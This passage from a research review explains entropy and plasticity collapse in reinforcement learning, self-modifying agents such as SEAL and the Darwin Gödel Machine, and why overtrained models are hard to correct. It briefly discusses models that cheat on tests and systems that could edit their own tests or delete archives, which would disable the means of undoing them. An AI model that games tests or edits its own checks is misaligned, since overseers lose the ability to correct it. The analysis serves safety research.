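Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can destabilize training. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the weights is:

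gradient = (1 ÷ σ) × Jᵀξ

*J* describes how the average action changes as the weights change. The typical size of ξ is about 1 whatever σ is, so the gradient grows as 1/σ. A change in the weights that moves the average action by 0.01 moves it by 0.02 standard deviations when σ is 0.5 but by 0.2 when σ is 0.05, so the same change affects the probabilities much more when σ is smaller.

Differentiating again brings in another factor of 1/σ. For a batch of *N* examples, the Hessian of PPO's objective has the form:

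Hessian = (M₁ + σM₂) ÷ (Nσ²)

*M₁* comes from *J*, and *M₂* from the curvature of the network's output. As σ approaches zero, *M₁* dominates and the sharpness grows as 1/σ².

If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, gradients become about 10 times larger and the sharpness about 100 times higher. The highest stable learning rate is 2 divided by the sharpness, so it falls to about a hundredth of its previous value, for example from 0.1 to 0.001.

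The effective rank of the Hessian can collapse too. Each example adds at most one curved direction to *M₁* per action dimension, and the other directions become flat by comparison. With eight joints and a batch of 128 examples, at most 1,024 directions stay strongly curved in a network with about 96,500 weights. Lewandowski and colleagues linked losing curved directions to losing plasticity.

This limit doesn't matter when batches are large. In Grieco and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, actions had seven dimensions and each batch had 24,576 examples, so the limit was about 172,000 curved directions, far more than the policy network's 6,700 weights.

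### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply to PPO policies that use the same σ for every action dimension. The simple 1/σ and 1/σ² rules hold only if σ also changes little between collecting the data and updating the policy. The gradient theorem assumes that the examples in a batch are independent and that a few extreme batches do not dominate the average.

Its lower bound also contains a factor that depends on the size of the advantages. With very little noise, the agent's actions are almost identical, so their advantages might shrink in proportion to σ and cancel the growth of the gradient. PPO implementations often prevent this by normalizing the advantages in each batch. When Grieco and colleagues estimated the factor during training, it neither vanished nor exploded.

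The researchers had no efficient way to estimate the constants in the sharpness theorem, so they measured the sharpness directly. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach target positions, resetting σ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Because σ changed much faster than the rest of the system, the resets helped isolate its effect. Over 30 runs, the gradient grew as σ^−1.24 and the sharpness as σ^−2.20, slightly faster than the theoretical minimum.

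Something besides σ also mattered. Between the first and last cycles, the fitted sharpness at a given σ rose about ninefold.

### The slippery floor and the locked joint

Grieco and colleagues then recorded σ in 100 runs of each method, using Dohare and colleagues' ant-like robot on its changing floor. With standard PPO, σ and the reward collapsed together. Weight decay, alone or with continual backpropagation, prevented both collapses. It may have acted on σ directly, because many PPO programs store the logarithm of σ as a trainable parameter, and pulling that logarithm toward zero moves σ toward 1.

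To separate the effects, they made σ follow a preset path:

- Standard PPO without weight decay, but with σ copied from the weight-decay runs, did about as well as those runs.
- When σ followed standard PPO's own collapsing path but the learning rate shrank in proportion to σ², the reward no longer collapsed. It leveled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods.

In the second experiment, smaller steps prevented the collapse, but the robot still did not adapt fully to new floors. Part of the reason may be that a fall in σ from 1 to 0.1 would cut the learning rate to 1% of its starting value.

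Grieco and colleagues also compared the final policies with the noise switched off. Weight decay and the copied σ gave equivalent results, while continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower. It had come out ahead when Dohare and colleagues tested policies with their noise on. Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why such remedies work. That may be true of this robot, but the same remedies helped image classifiers, which have no σ.

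The copied σ is a control test for lock-in, except that σ follows a preset path instead of staying fixed. PPO lowered its own exploration and stopped learning, but it kept learning when given a better σ. This is at least as close to lock-in as the Two Colors gridworld case, where the agent tuned its exploration away.

To test recovery, Grieco and colleagues trained the robot arm to reach its targets, then locked its base joint and trained for another 500 iterations. Some copies of the policy continued with an entropy bonus of 0, 0.001 or 0.01, and others had σ reset once to 1. The copies with the reset solved the new task within 100 iterations and did much better than the rest.

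They then tested one policy from each group on a real arm, choosing the run with the median reward after 100 iterations. Over 50 target points, on a scale where a perfect score is 0.1, the policy with the reset averaged 0.045. The others averaged between −0.009 and −0.013. Because this test used only one policy per group, it mainly confirms that the simulated results carry over, and the 30 simulated runs are stronger evidence.

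All the copies started with trained weights, so those weights could still learn the new task. The low σ had been hindering learning, and resetting it once from outside fixed the problem.

### Why entropy falls in language models

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer receives that advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

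A short derivation shows how training changes the entropy of the next token. The model gives each token a score *z*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities π.

1. If the scores change by small amounts Δz, each probability changes by π × (Δz − average Δz), where the average weights each token by its probability.
2. The probabilities still add up to 1, so the entropy changes by −Σ Δπ × log π.
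3. Putting the first expression into the second gives minus the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its score:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combine this with the policy-gradient update, in which Δz is the learning rate η times the token's probability times its advantage *A*:

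ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A)

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the more likely one earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. Their advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. The covariance is 0.071, so with a learning rate of 1 the entropy falls from 0.50 to about 0.43. If only the less likely token earns the reward, the covariance changes sign and the entropy rises to about 0.57.

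A pretrained model tends to be right more often when it is confident, so the covariance is usually positive and entropy falls. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training, rose and fell with the rate at which entropy was dropping, and was higher for easier problems.

The formula assumes that training can change the scores after each piece of text separately, but in a real network those scores depend on shared weights. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared successive saved versions of models in 11 training runs. The covariance still correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

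### A ceiling on reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They did nothing to keep entropy up. Of the total change over 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200. Accuracy *R* and entropy *H* followed a simple curve, with constants *a* and *b* that depended on the model and the data:

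R = −a × e^H + b

When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1, so the curve's maximum accuracy is *b* − *a*. With invented values of 0.2 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different reinforcement-learning algorithms produced the same curve.

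The curve also gives the share of the possible improvement that a model has already achieved. If a model's entropy falls from 0.188 to 0.070, it has made about 65% of the gain available at the start, whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

The ceiling applies only when training lets entropy fall freely. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) adjusted an entropy bonus during training to keep a 7-billion-parameter model close to its starting entropy. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for a model whose entropy collapsed. Cui and colleagues note that researchers using other models, or data from other policies, have seen different patterns.

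### Which tokens cause the fall

Cui and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a tiny share of tokens. In the first training step of one model, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

Jin and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. Training raises the probability of each token in a successful answer and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives. Since the model mostly chooses tokens that are already likely, those tokens keep gaining probability. Training on an unsuccessful answer lowers the probability of its tokens and spreads it across the alternatives. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages.

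A third explanation is clipping. PPO and GRPO often make several updates with the same batch of answers, and clipping limits how much those updates can change each token's probability. Once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more likely than when the model wrote the answer, raising its probability further doesn't improve the training objective. Likewise, once a token with a negative advantage is 20% less likely, lowering its probability further doesn't improve the objective.

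The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. The lower limit protects rare tokens from losing even more probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as expected, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

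Clipping cannot fully explain the fall in entropy, because entropy also fell when Cui and colleagues tested their formula in a run without clipping. Jin and colleagues also trained a model with a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Its entropy still fell from about 0.37 to 0.12, compared with a fall to 0.018 when they made four updates per batch.

The covariance formula largely reconciles these accounts. Covariance is high for likely tokens with a positive advantage and for rare tokens with a negative advantage, and clipping changes how much each kind contributes.

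Jin and colleagues found that training on less varied problems generally led to lower entropy. Even so, a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

### Ways to keep entropy up

An entropy bonus is the traditional remedy, but a fixed coefficient for it is hard to choose. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than the alternatives. Penalizing drift from the initial model also kept entropy steady but reduced accuracy.

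Jin and colleagues use an adaptive bonus whose coefficient rises by a fixed amount at each step if entropy is below a target and falls by the same amount otherwise. The bonus applies only while entropy is below the target.

Other remedies act on the tokens that cause the fall:

- **Asymmetric clipping** raises only the upper limit, for example from 20% to 28%, so that rare tokens have more room to grow.
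- **Clip-Cov**, from Cui and colleagues, picks a few tokens at random from those with high covariance and ignores their gradients.
- **KL-Cov**, also from Cui and colleagues, penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance.
- **Reweighting**, from Jin and colleagues, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls by 0.05 when entropy is below a target and rises by 0.05 when it is not.

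Jin and colleagues compared these methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The last column shows the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries.

| Method | Entropy | Accuracy per try | Solved within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
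| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.20 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Asymmetric clipping | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

The remedies raised entropy by very different amounts but hardly changed accuracy per try. They all increased the share of problems solved within 64 tries, but the differences are small. Two of the tests have only 30 questions, so solving one more problem on either raises the five-test average in the last column by 0.7 points.

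Choosing tokens carefully may not be essential. When Jin and colleagues ignored a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages, accuracy per try was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov, although entropy was much lower.

Cui and colleagues found larger benefits, especially in their bigger model. Over seven mathematics tests, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% with GRPO, 38.8% with asymmetric clipping, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%, 47.2%, 50.3% and 52.2%, in the same order. They suggest that the larger model had learned more in pretraining that exploration could bring out. Asymmetric clipping helped at first but later became unstable.

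These methods can also fail. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. In the second and third versions of the run, entropy exploded instead. Raising the upper clipping limit in the fourth version was not enough, and in the fifth, with Clip-Cov, entropy oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts.

Yu and colleagues saw a Clip-Cov run's accuracy on a standard mathematics test fall from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000, then stay near zero. The model had started writing until it reached its length limit, so it almost never gave a final answer. Because nearly every answer was wrong, most batches had no differences in reward for the model to learn from. This run was more firmly stuck than one with low entropy, because a model can't learn from even widely varied answers if they all score zero.

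### Rolling back after a collapse

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene only after exploration has collapsed. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls. An early choice, such as which person or place to investigate, can determine what the agent finds later, so a small loss of variety may cut off whole lines of research.

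Their system compares moving averages of entropy and of answer quality. If entropy drops sharply while answer quality stays flat, and this persists over several checks, the system does the following:

1. It restores the weights and the optimizer's stored averages from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.
2. It raises the entropy coefficient to 0.005.
3. It lowers the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.

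In the reported case, training resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and by step 25 the agent answered 42.3% of the questions on a web-research test, more than the original run, which continued without the change.

This result comes from one run, in which Tai and colleagues changed the bonus and the learning rate together. The slower learning rate alone could have reduced the loss of entropy. Because they also restored earlier weights, we can't tell whether the collapsed policy could have recovered with only a stronger bonus. A bonus has little effect on a policy that is almost certain of its actions, which is a good reason to return to a checkpoint where the policy was less certain.

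### Successful learning or collapse

Falling entropy is often just a result of successful learning. A model that stops making mistakes has fewer kinds of answer left to give. Yu and colleagues make this precise by splitting the entropy of complete answers into three parts, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer:

total entropy = entropy of right versus wrong + p × entropy among correct answers + (1 − p) × entropy among wrong answers

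Suppose a model uses two correct methods 25% of the time each and makes eight different errors, equally often, the rest of the time. Its total entropy is 2.08 nats, of which 0.69 comes from whether the answer is correct, 0.35 from which correct method it uses, and 1.04 from which error it makes. If training removes all the errors and leaves both methods at 50%, the entropy falls to 0.69. It also falls to 0.69 if training leaves one correct method and one error at 50% each, even though the model has then lost a correct method and is still wrong half the time.

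In the trained models that Yu and colleagues examined, wrong answers generally had higher entropy per token than correct ones, even on the same questions, so removing errors should lower average entropy. The training method GTPO drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but accuracy on the same mathematics test still rose from 48.6% to 61.0% in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.0% to 71.0% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

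Jin and colleagues found similar cases. One method worsened the collapse, ending with an entropy of 0.017, but averaged 45.5% per try on the mathematics tests, almost the best result in their comparison. Models with lower entropy also tended to score higher on a programming test (rank correlation −0.89), even though the models had trained only on mathematics.

However, accuracy per try can hide a loss of alternatives. After training, the share of problems that GTPO's models solved within 64 tries fell from 92.8% to 85.6% at one size and from 94.8% to 89.6% at the other. Yu and colleagues also grouped correct answers by method and calculated the effective number of methods as e^H, much like the effective rank of a layer. The trained models kept between 84% and almost 100% of this number, with GTPO lowest at both sizes. Models that kept more methods tended to solve more problems within 64 tries,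 but this finding is based on five or six models of each size, with a single run of each.

Overconfidence is another warning sign. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model assigned clearly higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. After GRPO, both probabilities rose and the gap between them narrowed. The effect was stronger in models with lower entropy.

Tai and colleagues identify collapse by a sharp fall in entropy with no improvement in results, but a model that has learned all it can would show the same pattern. Restoring exploration and checking whether learning resumes gives stronger evidence. It did resume in their resumed run, and more clearly in the robot arm, where one reset of σ let the same trained weights adapt to a locked joint. The language-model experiments did not include a comparable change of task, so they show that low entropy can limit further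 gains, but not whether a collapsed model would fail to adapt when the task changes.

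## Language-model systems that change their own training or code

Training can lower a language model's entropy, which limits what the model learns next as a side effect. Some systems alter their future learning more directly, by writing their own training data, choosing their own learning rate or rewriting the program that will make the next change. These changes can affect a model's weights, the code around the model or the procedure that produces improvements, and some are much easier to undo than others.

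### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, in which a model writes a "self-edit" and then trains on it. A self-edit can contain training text, training settings or both. The system has two loops:

1. The model reads a new passage, or a few solved examples of a puzzle, and writes several self-edits.
2. In the inner loop, a separate copy of the model trains on each self-edit.
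3. Each copy takes a test on the new material, and its score is the self-edit's reward.
4. In the outer loop, the original model trains on the self-edits that worked best, so that it writes more like them.

In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and then answered questions about them without seeing the text. It scored 32.7% before training and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Adding self-edits raised the score to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. The wording of the request mattered as much. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage instead of listing its implications, it scored 49.4% without the outer loop and 55.6% with it.

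In a second test, a 1-billion-parameter model chose its own learning rate, number of training passes and data variations for visual puzzles. The outer loop raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. A fixed configuration chosen by people reached 100%, but the experimenters had selected puzzles that a good configuration could solve. Every self-edit also started from the same weights, so lock-in could not occur, because a badly chosen learning rate could not affect the next puzzle.

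SEAL scores a self-edit after a single update, so an edit that teaches one passage well but makes the next one harder to learn still earns full reward. The outer loop may therefore have a short-horizon bias, which would matter in real use because the model would keep its updates.

### After many self-edits

Zweiger and colleagues also applied eight self-edits in a row, each for a new passage, and retested the model on the earlier passages after each one. Scores on those passages gradually declined but did not collapse. This forgetting is the only effect of repeated edits that the paper discusses. They also tested the model on each new passage just after its edit. Those scores could show whether the model was getting worse at learning new passages, but with eight edits and standard errors of about 3 percentage points, only a large decline would be visible.

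Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, used longer sequences, with 50 passages in each training round. They measured both accuracy on each passage right after its update and retention of earlier passages. If the model lost plasticity, its accuracy right after an update would be lower on late passages than on equally difficult early ones.

Their system, SCoL, lets the model choose which of its layers to update. The reward for a choice is:

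reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop on earlier passages

The constant λ sets how much forgetting counts in the reward. During training, the system tries ten choices for each passage and keeps the update with the highest reward, so each kept update changes the model that makes the choices for the next passage. The reward measures new learning and forgetting, but not how well the model will learn later passages.

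The policy that chooses layers can itself become too narrow. When Wang and colleagues trained the model to imitate its best choices, it soon settled on a few lists of layers. They switched to a method that compares better and worse choices and stops pushing them apart once the gap is large enough, which kept the choices more varied.

Other studies of repeated updates also focus on retention. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports on a model that learned six sets of facts in sequence and kept only 19.3% of its recall of the first. When half of the training material for each later set came from earlier sets, it kept 84.8%. The model learned some of the new facts less well with this mix, especially the second set, but that may reflect the smaller share of new material rather than a loss of plasticity. Average recall across all 3,000 facts was 12.6% without the old material and 31.0% with it, compared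 with 61.2% for a model that learned all the facts at once.

Some forgetting may be a failure to retrieve facts that are still in the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that after twenty updates, facts the model got wrong were still detectable in the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

No one appears to have run either test for lock-in on a long sequence of self-edits. A control copy would receive the same passages with fixed training settings. For the recovery test, experimenters could give both copies an unfamiliar kind of material and compare how quickly they learn it, much as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese.

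### Undoing changes to the weights

An engineer can undo weight updates by restoring a checkpoint, but this also erases anything useful the model has learned since. Removing one bad update from the middle of a series is harder, because later updates built on it. *STABLE* (2025) therefore adds a gate to SEAL that checks each self-edit for forgetting before accepting it, and rejects or scales down harmful ones. A gate that is too strict could stop a model from learning at all, but an engineer could easily loosen it.

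Restoring checkpoints can help even when the task stays the same. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In one long run, the share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. The model learned from its own answers, but it did not choose its learning rule, which was fixed.

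Lin also trained models in ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps, each starting where the last one ended. Accuracy repeatedly rose and then fell within a campaign, so a partial collapse did not prevent further learning. The final accuracy averaged 11.8%. It averaged 22.2% over three runs when each campaign started from the previous campaign's best checkpoint and stopped three steps after the step at which the previous campaign had peaked. Switching from REINFORCE to GRPO gave 20.7% without going back to earlier checkpoints. Combining GRPO with the stopping rule averaged 17.0%, because one of three runs collapsed in its last campaign.

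The stopping rule sets the length of each training campaign based on when the previous one peaked, and it can shorten training much faster than it can lengthen it. If a 20-step campaign peaks at step 1, the next campaign lasts only four steps. Because no campaign can peak after its last step, the limit can then grow by at most three steps per campaign, so it takes six more campaigns to pass 20. The limit never falls below three steps, so the rule can slow learning but not stop it.

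### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the code around a language model but not the model's weights. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming problems instead.

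The system starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have another language model read the records of the parent's failures and propose one improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

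Better agents are more likely to become parents, as are those with few working offspring:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + working offspring)

An agent that solves 50% of problems and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent with no offspring that solves 20%. No imperfect agent's weight reaches zero, so the search can always return to an old version.

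After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, compared with 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the system removed. The scores below come from subsets of each benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
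|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. One bad change can then hamper all later ones. For example, an agent might change its editing tool in a way that makes it often fail on long files. The agent may still pass a basic editing check, but it must now use the faulty tool to repair itself. With an archive, the system can branch off from an agent that has the old tool. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two changes that lowered its score, and the search recovered from both.

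The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it may not have lost its ability to change itself. Only 26 of its 80 new agents (32.5%) could edit code, compared with 41 of 80 (51.3%) for the full system. But the share was also 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes, so by this measure the latest agents were neither better nor worse than the first at producing working successors.

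This comparison also does not isolate the effect of self-modification, because the version with a fixed modifier still had its archive. The experimenters did not include a version with a fixed modifier and no archive, which they would need to isolate that effect. They also did not change the task after a lineage had stalled, so they did not test whether a stalled lineage could recover.

Code is easier to restore than weights because an engineer can read each change and often undo it without undoing the others. Something outside the agent must still keep the old version and detect that the new one is worse. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrote their own tools, written strategies and notes between games, with no archive of earlier versions to branch from. New files had to pass basic checks but could still make the agent play worse.

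In the harder of two chess settings, Claude Fable 5 improved over 20 rounds from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% across the last five checkpoints. Other agents stayed about the same or declined. In the dungeon game NetHack, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until an error in making a tool caused a sharp drop at the final checkpoint. The experiment ended there, so it does not show whether the agent could have repaired the tool.

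Singh and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean the score gained per dollar spent on learning, which differs from the ability to learn something new. If an agent gains 30 points for $500 and then spends another $500 without improving, its average falls from 60 to 30 points per $1,000. The agent may have become unable to learn, or it may have little left to learn from those games.

### Changing how improvements are made

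The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to propose its changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. In a hyperagent, one part of the program does a task and another, the meta agent, rewrites both parts. In the main experiments, the hyperagent did not control the archive, the choice of parents or the tests.

The archive also helped in predicting which research papers a conference would accept. The full system reached a median accuracy of 71.0% over five runs. Without an archive, the median stayed at zero, although the confidence interval extended to 56.0%. The first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the early gains came from fixing the format.

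This study also directly tested whether self-modification changes a system's ability to improve. The experimenters froze the meta agents of hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot control, then gave them 50 attempts to produce a better agent for grading mathematics solutions. The table shows the median gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Gain |
|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0 |
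| Evolved task agent, original meta agent | 10 |
| Original task agent, evolved meta agent | 62 |
| Both parts evolved | 63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, which had added features such as a record of past results and a memory of what had worked. The system had become better at improving agents and could apply this skill to a new task, which is the opposite of lock-in. However, Zhang and colleagues chose hyperagents whose descendants had improved the most, so the result shows that self-modification can raise the ability to improve, but not how often it lowers that ability.

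The evolved hyperagents and the original one kept modifying themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. The evolved ones reached 64.0% and the original reached 61.0%, not a significant difference. The evolved hyperagents could still adapt to a new task, and the original largely caught up once it could edit its own meta agent.

An agent with a high score may not produce good successors. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by judging each agent by the results of all its descendants. This lengthens the horizon of selection. In evolutionary algorithms, selection over a short horizon can drive mutation rates toward zero. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead changes how an agent decides what to modify, by comparing the results of several agents rather than examining one agent's failure, as earlier systems did.

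A bad edit to a meta agent is as easy to reverse as any other code change, if a sound outside procedure decides when to do so. Outside selection played the same role when Metz and colleagues let learned optimizers train one another. If a system could also edit its tests, delete its archive or change how it chooses parents, one bad edit could disable the means of undoing it. Zhang and colleagues report preliminary experiments with editable parent selection, but no one appears to have tested whether a system that controls all these parts can recover from such an edit.

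### Stopping early and restarting

A system can also stop improving because it declares its work finished. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six language models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behavior, in 54 runs with three goals. Whether a model declared a run finished depended mainly on which model it was and much less on the goal. An engineer can easily restart such a run because the weights have not changed, and continuing some of the finished runs would show whether they had stopped too soon.

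Other systems detect when improvement stalls and respond to it. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that tracks a smoothed measure of improvement per unit of added data. If this measure stays below a threshold for long enough, the loop changes how it tests the model, because a flat score may mean the tests no longer reveal the model's remaining weaknesses. It first diagnoses errors in more detail, then uses harder problems, and finally uses related tasks.

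In *AutoRL* (2026), a team of AI agents adjusts a model's reinforcement learning during training. One model's accuracy stalled, with a peak of 29.7%, and was 29.2% at step 130. After the agents made several changes, it reached 32.9% at step 135 and 41.6% at step 180. The task had not changed, so this is not a full test of recovery. Comparing the model with a copy left on the old settings would show how much of the gain came from the agents' changes.

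## Correcting a deployed model that learns less well

When developers find that a model gives dangerous advice or cheats on tests, they can train it further to change its behavior. This could be harder if the model has become worse at learning. The argument for concern runs as follows:

1. Correcting a model means training it further.
2. Long training, or training that a system tunes for itself, can reduce what further training achieves.
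3. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the harder it may therefore be to fix.

The first premise holds for faults in the weights. Developers can also filter a model's outputs or rewrite its system prompt, but neither changes what the model has learned.

The second premise depends on how much worse the learning gets. Suppose a correction takes 10 million tokens on a new model and 20 million on an old one. Even 20 million is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Reduced plasticity becomes a serious obstacle only if extra training stops helping or damages abilities the model should keep.

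### Overtrained models

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports damage of this kind in OLMo-1B. Springer, Goyal and colleagues took checkpoints that the model's developers had published from throughout pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning, but afterwards the one from 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. It did no better than checkpoints from about 1.5 trillion tokens.

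The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The onset law from the language-cycle experiments would not predict a decline before about 9 trillion tokens.

Because the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained longer. Eventually this extra harm outweighed the benefit of more pretraining, and this happened sooner with more noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

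Springer and colleagues call this "progressive sensitivity" and explain it with a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise more to distort. In the idealized case, with noise of size γ in a network of width *d*, learning the pattern changes the loss after noise by:

change = 2dγ²σ − σ²

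If *d* is 100 and γ is 0.05, then 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 changes the loss by 1 − 4 = −3. Learning one of strength 0.2 changes it by 0.1 − 0.04 = +0.06, which makes the network slightly worse. Late in training only weak patterns remain, and learning each one makes the network more fragile.

### Rigid or sensitive

During further training, a rigid model changes too little, while a sensitive model changes easily but loses abilities it should keep. The two problems need different remedies because a higher learning rate or fresh units might help a rigid model but would probably do more damage to a sensitive one.

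Most of the evidence from Springer and colleagues points to sensitivity. They fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model on six tasks, choosing the learning rate that suited each one. Very long pretraining eventually raised the error on general web text for four of the tasks, but raised the error on the new task itself for only two. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, later checkpoints kept improving at the new task while losing more of their old abilities. A lower learning rate limited the damage to old abilities, but could leave the new task only partly learned.

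Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from a small change in the weights as:

rise in loss on old data ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

Moving the weights half as far cuts the forgetting to a quarter, and halving the curvature of the loss on the old data in the direction of the move cuts it to half.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the rise in curvature to developers lowering the learning rate during pretraining, not just to the number of tokens. Two of the models they examined, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant rate until a final decay phase. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

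The timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues caution that it does not prove cause and effect. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished training at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. The longer runs also included more steps at low learning rates, so both explanations may be partly right.

Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters at a range of learning rates. When they compared versions with the same training loss on the new task, those trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. They recommend the lowest rate at which the model still learns the new task well.

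Some models have both problems, as Kim and colleagues found when they tested later OLMo checkpoints. They suggest starting further training from a checkpoint about halfway through pretraining, which is more adaptable than the final one and more capable than an early one.

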